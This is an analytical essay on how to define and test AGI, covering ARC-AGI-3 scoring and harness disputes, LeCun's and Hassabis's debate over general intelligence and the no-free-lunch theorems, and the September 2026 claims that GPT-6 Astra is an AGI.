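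By the end of that year, the foundation suspected that developers were again gaining skill through extensive training rather than efficient learning, whether or not they meant to. The private puzzles were new but resembled the public ones, so a company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. As evidence, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers, without mentioning colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours the puzzles use. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell how much this familiarity with the puzzles helped.

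### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games and one another. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and have different rules.

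The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level, so it penalizes blind trial and error. If *h* is the number of actions for a fairly typical person who completed the level and *a* is the number for the AI, the AI's score for the level is

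(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The leading models did extremely badly at first. The best at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models and explains how they failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should use them together to copy a pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout. Opus also won the first level of a game with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, which then ruined its attempt at the second level.

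### Two harnesses and two scores

Scores rose quickly over the summer, and disagreement grew about how to measure them. In the foundation's standard harness, a model has to choose what to write in its notes after each action and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way. OpenAI then got 38.3% from it with two settings of its own, one that keeps the model's reasoning between actions and one that summarises older material instead of cutting it off.

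Chollet ruled that a harness is unfair if it was designed for the test or contains knowledge of the test's format, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable. This distinction is sensible. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it, so much of the intelligence in the successful run had come from the researchers.

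In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, measured by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% under OpenAI's settings even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness.

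However, the higher score seems more appropriate for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness shows how models compare with each other under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions too.

By November, several models had nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These results probably used the companies' own settings, since the same list gives 99.95% for GPT-6. Smaller models were still far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that a model can do well on the earlier puzzles and still lack something the games require.

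### What the action count leaves out

Astra was also more efficient than people, at least by the test's own measure. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run at maximum reasoning effort with OpenAI's settings. The median covers only people who completed the level, so those who got stuck didn't make the comparison easier for Astra.

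But thinking doesn't count as an action. Once a model has worked out a game's rules, it can try thousands of moves in its reasoning and carry out only the best ones. The foundation intended the action count to stand for time, computing and risk as well as data. The count reflects data and risk fairly well, since a player who makes fewer moves sees less of the game and has fewer chances to lose, but it reflects computing badly because the model can compute without making any moves.

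The computing for Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the human players received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize also estimated that a human brain, using 20 watts for a 90-minute session of nine games, would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Comparing this with OpenAI's price isn't fair, because the price covers more than electricity, but it suggests that Astra would do much worse under a definition that counts energy, such as Bennett's. Chollet's original formula leaves energy out, although he suggested that others might add it.

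Omitting training data is more serious, because Chollet's formula does count it. The action count measures something like experience, *E*, but has no term for priors, *P*. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of text before it played its first game, and the pre-programmed card player shows that a system can seem to learn quickly when it already has most of the answer. The foundation tried to control for this by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike anything a model could have practised on. Chollet's formula also counts only relevant knowledge, so Astra's knowledge of Roman history, for example, hardly matters. The human players had priors too, including years of handling objects and, in many cases, playing video games. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it learned new games efficiently once it had been trained, but not that it needed as little data as a person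 to become such a good learner.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize defines an AGI as a system that can acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). But the foundation did not call Astra an AGI, explaining that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is more complex and open-ended. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the model's abilities were.

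This reply could be principled, or it could be a convenient way to change the standard. It is logically sound, because learning one kind of game efficiently doesn't show that a system can learn every skill people can. The limits are also real. In a deterministic game, a single failed move shows the move doesn't work there. A new salesperson whose pitch fails can't tell whether the pitch was bad or the customer was in a hurry, and has to learn from many such uncertain results. Chollet's 2019 definition already allowed for tasks that involve chance, so ARC Prize didn't invent this requirement after seeing Astra's score. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI.

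Astra's low score on the Remote Labor Index supports some caution. But the freelancers had practised their trades for years, so the index mainly compares existing skills. A better test of Chollet's definition would give a model the lessons and practice that an architect gets, and measure how much of that training it needs.

The suspicion that the target has moved also has some basis. ARC Prize had expected AI and people to keep differing in the number of actions they took, even once an AI could finish the games, but Astra proved this wrong. In its paper, the foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", so each test was always going to have a successor.

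The rule for choosing the successor test should stay fixed. Chollet proposed one in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Under that rule, a harder test is legitimate as long as ordinary people can pass it. Yet ARC Prize is now considering tests of "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI improves itself, and of "open-ended innovation". Most people have never designed an AI system or made a major discovery. A machine that failed such a test might still learn everything an ordinary person can, so refusing to call it AGI because of that failure would raise the standard.

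A weakness of Chollet's rule is that designers who can't think of another suitable task may only have run out of ideas. For now, such tasks are easy to find if physical ones count. Folding towels in a stranger's home, for example, is still easy for most people and hard for robots.

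## Whether any mind can operate in any context

Like most definitions of AGI, Chollet's rule for recognising it treats people as the example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, thinks people are a bad example because they are specialists too. If he is right, nobody has met the any-context criterion, and it is unclear whether any mind could.

### LeCun's case against general intelligence

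In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which only looks general to humans. In a Paris talk in February 2025, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called AGI a misnomer and said that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, which sets out the argument in full.

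Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. According to LeCun, strong play requires searching through a huge number of possible continuations, and people can't hold enough of them in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that evolution made people very good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people then mistook these abilities for the full range of possible abilities.

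The chess example is weaker than it looks, because it concerns performance rather than generality. Carlsen can play chess, even if he plays it worse than a machine. It's also unclear what being "objectively" good at chess would mean, since today's best program would be bad compared with a much stronger one.

LeCun has a better example, of something people might be unable to learn at all. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Fibres from neighbouring points in the image end up close together in the visual cortex, where cells mostly connect to their neighbours. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he imagines cutting the nerve and reconnecting its fibres in a random order. No information would be lost, but he predicts that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation happened in infancy. Signals from neighbouring points would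 reach unconnected cells. The visual cortex therefore suits a world in which nearby points usually belong to the same object, and it can't learn just any pattern.

This seems plausible for the visual cortex, but a person has other ways to solve the problem. Neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness, so a computer could record which fibres are active together and work out which ones belong side by side. A scientist could write that program even if her own visual cortex could never do the same. Similarly, people can't hear most of the calls that bats navigate by, but researchers detected them with electronic equipment in the 1930s.

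LeCun thinks people feel general because they can't imagine the tasks that lie beyond their comprehension. He compares this to how physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, leaving out the position and momentum of each molecule. The molecules might move in some strongly structured way that people aren't equipped to notice. The case of the bats shows that people can discover some of their blind spots, though they may never discover them all.

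### Counting the possible tasks

LeCun also supports his view with a calculation. Suppose someone looks at 10 switches, each on or off, and must answer "yes" or "no". The switches have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible settings. A rule gives one answer for each setting, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules, a number with 309 digits. If each of the optic nerve's million fibres is either active or inactive, the fibres have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible settings, and the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of that number. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules, which is why LeCun calls people "ridiculously specialized".

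But the calculation applies to every physical system. A machine can learn any rule for 10 switches by storing 1,024 answers, which would fit in a text message. For 300 switches it would need to store about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> answers, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Every possible mind is therefore specialised in the same sense that people are. The calculation is a good objection to a definition that requires an AGI to be able to learn every rule, but it doesn't show that people are narrower than a machine could be.

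The count also gives every rule equal weight, although nearly all rules have no pattern. There are fewer than 2<sup>925</sup> descriptions of 924 bits or fewer, so fewer than one rule in 10<sup>29</sup> has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the full list of 1,024 answers. A rule that someone might care about, such as "answer yes if most of the switches are on", is an extremely rare exception.

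### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), which proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on the rest.

A small example shows why. Each of three boxes, A, B and C, either holds a prize or is empty, which gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box at a time until it finds a prize. The table gives the number of boxes the searcher opens under two different search orders.

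| Boxes that hold a prize | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 3 |
| B only | 2 | 2 |
| C only | 3 | 1 |
| None | Never | Never |

The two orders do well in different arrangements, but their totals are the same. Each finds a prize on the first look in four arrangements, on the second in two, on the third in one, and finds none in one. The other four orders have the same totals. A searcher can't improve on this by using what it has already seen. If A is empty, four arrangements of B and C remain, and B and C each hold a prize in two of them.

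Larger problems work the same way. A program that looks for the highest point in a landscape does no better on average by walking uphill than by walking downhill, if the average is taken over all possible landscapes. Most of those landscapes are completely jagged, so the height of one point offers no clue to the height of the next.

The theorem assumes that the numbers of options and results are finite, which is always true on a digital computer. It also assumes that looking in the same box twice doesn't count as a second look, and that the score depends only on what the searcher finds, not on computing time. Most importantly, it assumes that every possible problem has the same weight in the average.

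*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) discusses a sharper version, which covers smaller sets of equally weighted problems. All methods perform equally well on such a set if and only if it is "closed under permutation", which for the boxes means that moving the contents around always produces another arrangement in the set. The condition holds if there is exactly one prize and it could be in any box, so every search order is then equally good. But suppose the prizes always fill two adjacent boxes, either A and B or B and C. Swapping the contents of B and C in the first arrangement would put the prizes in A and C, which isn't allowed, so the condition fails and some search orders are better than others. A searcher that opens B first always finds a prize immediately, while one that opens A first does so only half the time.

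Similar theorems apply to learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two. Under the first, every learner gets an average of 50% of new examples right over all possible yes-or-no problems, no better than tossing a coin. Under the second, every learner has at least one problem on which it will probably do badly although some other learner does perfectly. The second result doesn't depend on how anyone weights the problems, but it is a much milder limitation.

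Goldfeder and colleagues infer from the no-free-lunch theorem that no machine could meet a definition covering "literally anything computable". They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them.

But an AGI doesn't have to be the best at everything. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and less about skin than a dermatologist, but can treat many common heart and skin problems. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every problem, but it doesn't limit how many of the problems that come up in practice one system can handle well enough. The argument about energy assumes that a system has to divide its energy among all tasks in advance. A system that learns can wait and use its energy on the tasks it meets, and a skill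 such as reading will help with thousands of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on one task can improve performance on others with a shared structure, but they point out that training on conflicting tasks can make a system worse at each. They doubt that a single AI could predict how proteins fold and also fold laundry as well as two specialists could, unless it had specialised parts. They may be right, but definitions of AGI apply to the whole system, which can be general even if it has specialised parts, as the human brain does.

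### Why real problems are easier

The no-free-lunch theorem matters for AGI only if real problems resemble a random draw from all possible ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption "absurd when applied to any real world situations". If it were true, experience would be no guide to the future, so learning would be futile. Wolpert and Macready, who proved the theorem, explained that a method's average performance depends on how well it fits the problems that actually occur, which is why many search methods work well in practice.

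Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one kind of learner could handle data it was not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged the numbers as images, and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise pictures. The tables had no spatial structure for the networks to exploit, but the researchers still proved that much of what the networks learned would carry over to new examples.

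Goldblum and colleagues argue that data from very different fields tend to have short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased toward patterns with short descriptions. Even untrained language models were more likely to generate simple sequences of numbers. Legg and Hutter's definition gives simple environments more weight, whereas Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that the problems people care about are simpler than random ones.

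LeCun might point out that people collected these data because they expected to find something predictable in them, so the results don't show that everything in the universe is equally regular. There may be kinds of structure that neither people nor their neural networks are good at finding. However, this matters only to someone who thinks an AGI must handle those too.

### Hassabis's answer

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. But he calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind modern AI meet this standard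 because they are approximately Turing machines, Alan Turing's idealised computers.

Hassabis is impressed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He expects Carlsen to play imperfectly, since Carlsen has limited memory and limited time to choose a move.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is "far from obvious" that brains are approximately Turing machines, and that it wouldn't matter if they were. People have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and an ability that would take a billion years to use has no practical value.

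Hassabis's standard has another problem, because "learn" could mean two things. If a system counts as able to learn a task whenever someone could give it the right instructions, the standard is too easy to meet, because every programmable computer can then learn anything computable, even a laptop with no software on it. But if the system has to work out the answer from experience, no computer program can learn everything computable. For any program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone could write a second program that runs the first one, reads its prediction and outputs the other digit. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long it practises. A better method or more memory doesn't help, because someone could write another program to do the same to the improved version.

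If brains are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis believes, this argument applies to them as well. If an opponent had a perfect simulation of a person's brain, she would lose every time she tried to guess the opponent's next move. So no amount of time and memory would let a mind of this kind cope with every possible situation. This hardly makes people less intelligent, because nobody meets such an opponent in ordinary life.

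Hassabis's point about invention is more convincing because it concerns what people have done with finite brains. Hunter-gatherers did not need aircraft design or number theory as they evolved, but people learned both. Goldfeder and colleagues say people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but that range must be very wide if it includes designing a 747.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that real systems must specialise to some extent, and neither thinks people can do everything. LeCun even expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and a comment in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI.

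They do disagree about whether a brain with unlimited time and memory could learn anything computable, and whether that idealised ability should count in deciding what is general. The most practically important disagreement is about how to build AI. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend strong specialists that work together, and LeCun told the podcast that language models would not lead to human-level AI. Researchers can test those claims however they define "general".

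### What the theorems about AGI rule out

A definition of AGI that doesn't require a machine to work in every possible situation has to say which situations count. *The Relativity of AGI* builds this requirement into its definition and proves that the same machine can be an AGI under one set of task probabilities and not under another. The proof takes one task that the machine does well and one that it does badly. The machine qualifies as an AGI if it meets only the first task, but not if it meets only the second.

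The paper concludes that calling a machine an AGI, or predicting when one will arrive, has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks. This demand is reasonable, but it doesn't make generality a matter of opinion. A vaccine's effectiveness also depends on which strains of a virus are circulating, and doctors can still measure it.

The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can stop a machine from being an AGI, but its proof doesn't support this in general. A tiny change is enough only if the machine already fails almost as many tasks as the definition allows. For example, if a definition lets a machine fail 5% of its tasks and it fails 1%, the change has to move at least 4% of the probability to tasks that it fails to take it over the limit.

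The paper also considers a machine that has to do well whatever the probabilities of meeting each task. Its overall score is then its score on its worst task, because it might meet no other. This is a serious problem for the strictest any-context criterion, since a single weakness would disqualify a machine or a person. A usable definition therefore has to tolerate some failures, even if it covers only familiar human situations.

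The paper shows that AGI is "undecidable", meaning that no program can examine every possible program and always decide correctly which ones are AGIs. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, if some programs have it and others lack it. Being an AGI is such a property. An AGI couldn't always decide correctly either, and the paper infers that a machine can't improve itself by a process that relies on certifying that each new version is an AGI.

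This rules out much less than it seems to. By the same theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program sorts names alphabetically, but programmers can still prove that a particular sorting program works. Similarly, people who want to know whether a machine is an AGI need to examine only that machine. A self-improving machine could also test its successor without a method that works for all successors.

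Rice's theorem also probably doesn't apply to every case the paper intends. The theorem depends on programs being able to run forever, but the paper's definition includes a budget for time and computing. If the budget is fixed and there are only finitely many tasks, evaluators could in principle test a system on all of them and count the failures.

When there are too many tasks to run, evaluators can test a random sample. A machine that fails at least 1% of the tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 in a random sample, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.049. Passing all 300 would therefore be good evidence that the machine will rarely fail on later tasks from the same source. Tasks from a different source would require a new test.

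### Four readings of "any context"

"Any context" can mean every possible context, every context that people can handle, or every context that matters. It can also mean every context after enough time to learn, but this reading doesn't specify which contexts are included, so it has to be combined with one of the other three. These readings are close to the options in Goldfeder and colleagues' map of definitions. The table shows which objections apply to each reading.

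| Objection | Every possible context | Every context people can handle | Every context that matters | Every context after time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are too many possible rules to store | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the scope is unlimited |
| No method is better than another on average | Applies if all contexts count equally | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the scope is unlimited and all contexts count equally |
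| An opponent can defeat any given predictor | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies only if such opponents matter | Applies only if the scope is unlimited |
| Human abilities aren't truly general | Doesn't apply | Applies to the name | Doesn't apply | Depends on the scope |
| The scope is unclear | Doesn't apply | Applies until someone says which people | Applies | Depends on the scope |
| One failure is enough to disqualify a machine | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

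No machine can satisfy the first reading. Even if a definition gives simple contexts more weight, as universal intelligence does, a machine can only score well on average and will still fail in some contexts. *The Relativity of AGI* points out that an unrestricted set of tasks also includes some that no program can do, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. A defender could reply that a machine acts appropriately if it admits that it can't do an impossible task. That reply doesn't cover the opponent who always outputs the digit the machine didn't predict, because a better-informed predictor could get those digits right, so the task isn't impossible.

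None of the theorems counts against the second reading, because people already handle these contexts with finite brains. Newell and Simon's definition fits this reading, since they limited it to the scope of human action and to manageable speed and complexity. If an AGI must match one person, a single finite mind is enough. If it must do everything that any person can do, there is no human example of one mind that can do it all, but the combined abilities of several billion finite brains are still finite. A machine might need enormous amounts of memory and training to match them, but that is an engineering problem rather than a contradiction.

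Goldfeder and colleagues' remaining objection to the second reading is that calling human abilities "general" is inconsistent. But the word rarely means "unlimited". A general hospital doesn't treat every disease, but it treats a much wider range than an eye clinic does. "General" can likewise describe people and machines with broad abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better point when they warn that copying human abilities is too narrow a goal for AI, because some of the most useful tasks are ones that people can't do. This is a reason to want more than AGI, but it doesn't show that the concept is incoherent.

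Allowing time to learn makes every scope easier, because a machine no longer has to know beforehand what each context requires. The criterion still isn't trivial, because a definition has to limit that time. A machine that took 500 years to learn bookkeeping wouldn't be much use. In some contexts, the first mistake is also so serious that there's no chance to learn from it. A new pilot can practise landings in a simulator, but a machine that learned them by trial and error in a real aircraft would not be acting appropriately.

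The most defensible version of the any-context criterion would require a machine to become competent, with a reasonable amount of practice, in any kind of situation that people can learn to handle. It would allow occasional failures, because "any" would mean only that nobody may exclude a subject in advance.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the word "general" and aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They define it as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to tasks outside the human domain "that have utility". They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. An SAI must be able to learn each of these skills when needed, but it need not have them all at once. They hope this avoids their own objection about finite resources.

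Their definition is closest to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, but they reject his use of people as the benchmark. SAI is in one respect more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because it must be able to surpass people at every human task, from plumbing to composing symphonies, while many definitions only require a machine to match them. If learning skills as needed makes this feasible with finite resources, it should also make a learning-based definition of AGI feasible. SAI would then have no advantage in feasibility, and the case for it would depend on whether it sets a better goal.

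The scope of SAI is also uncertain. The paper's summary describes a system that can learn to exceed people at anything *important* they can do, but the formal definition covers *any* task they can do, and requires a task to be useful only if people can't do it. The formal definition therefore includes being able to learn tiddlywinks, but the summary may not.

Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks to have utility in order to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They leave utility undefined because they consider its exact definition largely separate from their argument, but the definition can change which system adapts faster. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and plumbing in 100 hours, while another needs 20 hours for each. If the two skills are equally important, the first system takes 50.5 hours on average and the second takes 20, so the second adapts faster. If bookkeeping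 has 90% of the weight, the first system's average falls to 10.9 hours and it adapts faster.

"Important" is therefore no clearer than "general", and in one way it is less clear. People can compare how broad two systems are without agreeing on what is valuable, at least when one can do everything the other can and more. To decide what is important, they have to say for whom and when. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, and a few decades later it became a basis for encryption. A system limited to what seemed important in 1940 might never have learned number theory. A hospital or an airline can avoid this difficulty by listing the tasks it needs a machine to learn, which makes both words unnecessary.

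## Whether the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI

Checking a claim that AGI has arrived requires knowing which definition of AGI the speaker means. The two best-known claims of 2026 did not include a definition, so researchers had to supply their own standards to judge them.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch briefing for the press, Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. According to Fried, Brockman left users to decide whether it qualified and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

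Brockman came closest to giving a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will call AGI. A poll could test it, but the result might change as people got used to chatbots, even if the model stayed the same.

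A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such announcement of the year. If he was right the first time, Astra can't be what brought AGI about. Both men's companies gain from the claim, which is a good reason to ask what would count against it, though it doesn't make the claim false.

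OpenAI's other leaders gave different answers. A week before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman, who had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said that the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. At about the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen said OpenAI had come 80% of the way. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) compares these statements in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) and treats the disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived. That doesn't follow, because the three men may have agreed about what Astra could do but set different thresholds for AGI.

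### What researchers said in reply

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) includes an interview with Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute. Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

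Walsh's challenge is strong if AGI must do everything people can do, because a single failure would then disqualify a machine. It is weaker if AGI needs only most human abilities. Adults also fail at things that eight-year-olds can do, such as picking up the accent of a new language. Under this second standard, Astra's failures would count against it only if they were numerous or affected an ability that many other tasks depend on.

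Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to measure Astra against. She questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, in which environments and with what tools. She therefore concluded that Astra has not achieved AGI. Her premise supports a slightly different conclusion, that nobody can say whether Astra has achieved AGI until someone chooses a definition.

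Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, used Astra and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. This doesn't count against calling Astra an AGI, because a machine can match people without exceeding them. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is more relevant. But Astra has helped to prove new theorems about the gaps between prime numbers, and anyone who doesn't consider that creative should propose a test for creativity.

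Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, wrote on the day of Astra's release that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization.

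OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes one coding benchmark on which the company gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid creating unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimize them for the benchmark. Any customer could write such instructions, so they matter less than ones containing knowledge of the test. But a person who needed them before every job would seem less capable than one who didn't.

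### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

On September 10, the AGI Society, a research group associated with the field's conference and journal, published a more systematic reply, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The reply notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore assesses Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test and recent benchmarks, while stating that the field has no generally accepted test.

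Researchers have not given Astra many of the field's tests. The evidence on the Turing test comes from earlier GPT models, as does the evidence on the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by its design. Astra may or may not have the untested abilities, so these gaps don't count against it, but they weaken any claim that it has passed the tests.

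The other difficulty is that Astra's results are very uneven. The table compares some of them with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, using figures from OpenAI's release post.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks at a command line) | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
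| AutomationBench (professional workflows) | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Without human results on the same tasks, Astra's scores of 41.4% and 97.6% can't show whether it meets a definition of AGI based on human ability. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, and an ordinary office worker might score above or below 41.4% on AutomationBench.

The comparison with Fable 5.1 makes it hard to argue that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. Astra is well ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 is ahead on the academic questions and nearly level on the command-line tasks. If a broad set of good scores is enough for AGI, both models probably qualify, and some older ones may too. If AGI requires something more, Astra's lead on several benchmarks isn't enough to qualify it.

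### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

One of the tests in the comparison has a clear threshold. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges deciding. In outline, the tasks are to:

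1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
2. do the same with a new novel
3. write engaging biographies and obituaries without making anything up
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
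7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage would break even on average only if his chance of winning were 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

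The AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. That seems right, because the tasks differ so much that a system built for one would be little help with most of the others. But failing the test is weak evidence that a system falls short of human generality. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, and nobody can reach eight without doing at least one of them, so almost every human would fail. The test is this hard because Marcus drew the tasks from two of his earlier essays, which covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans.

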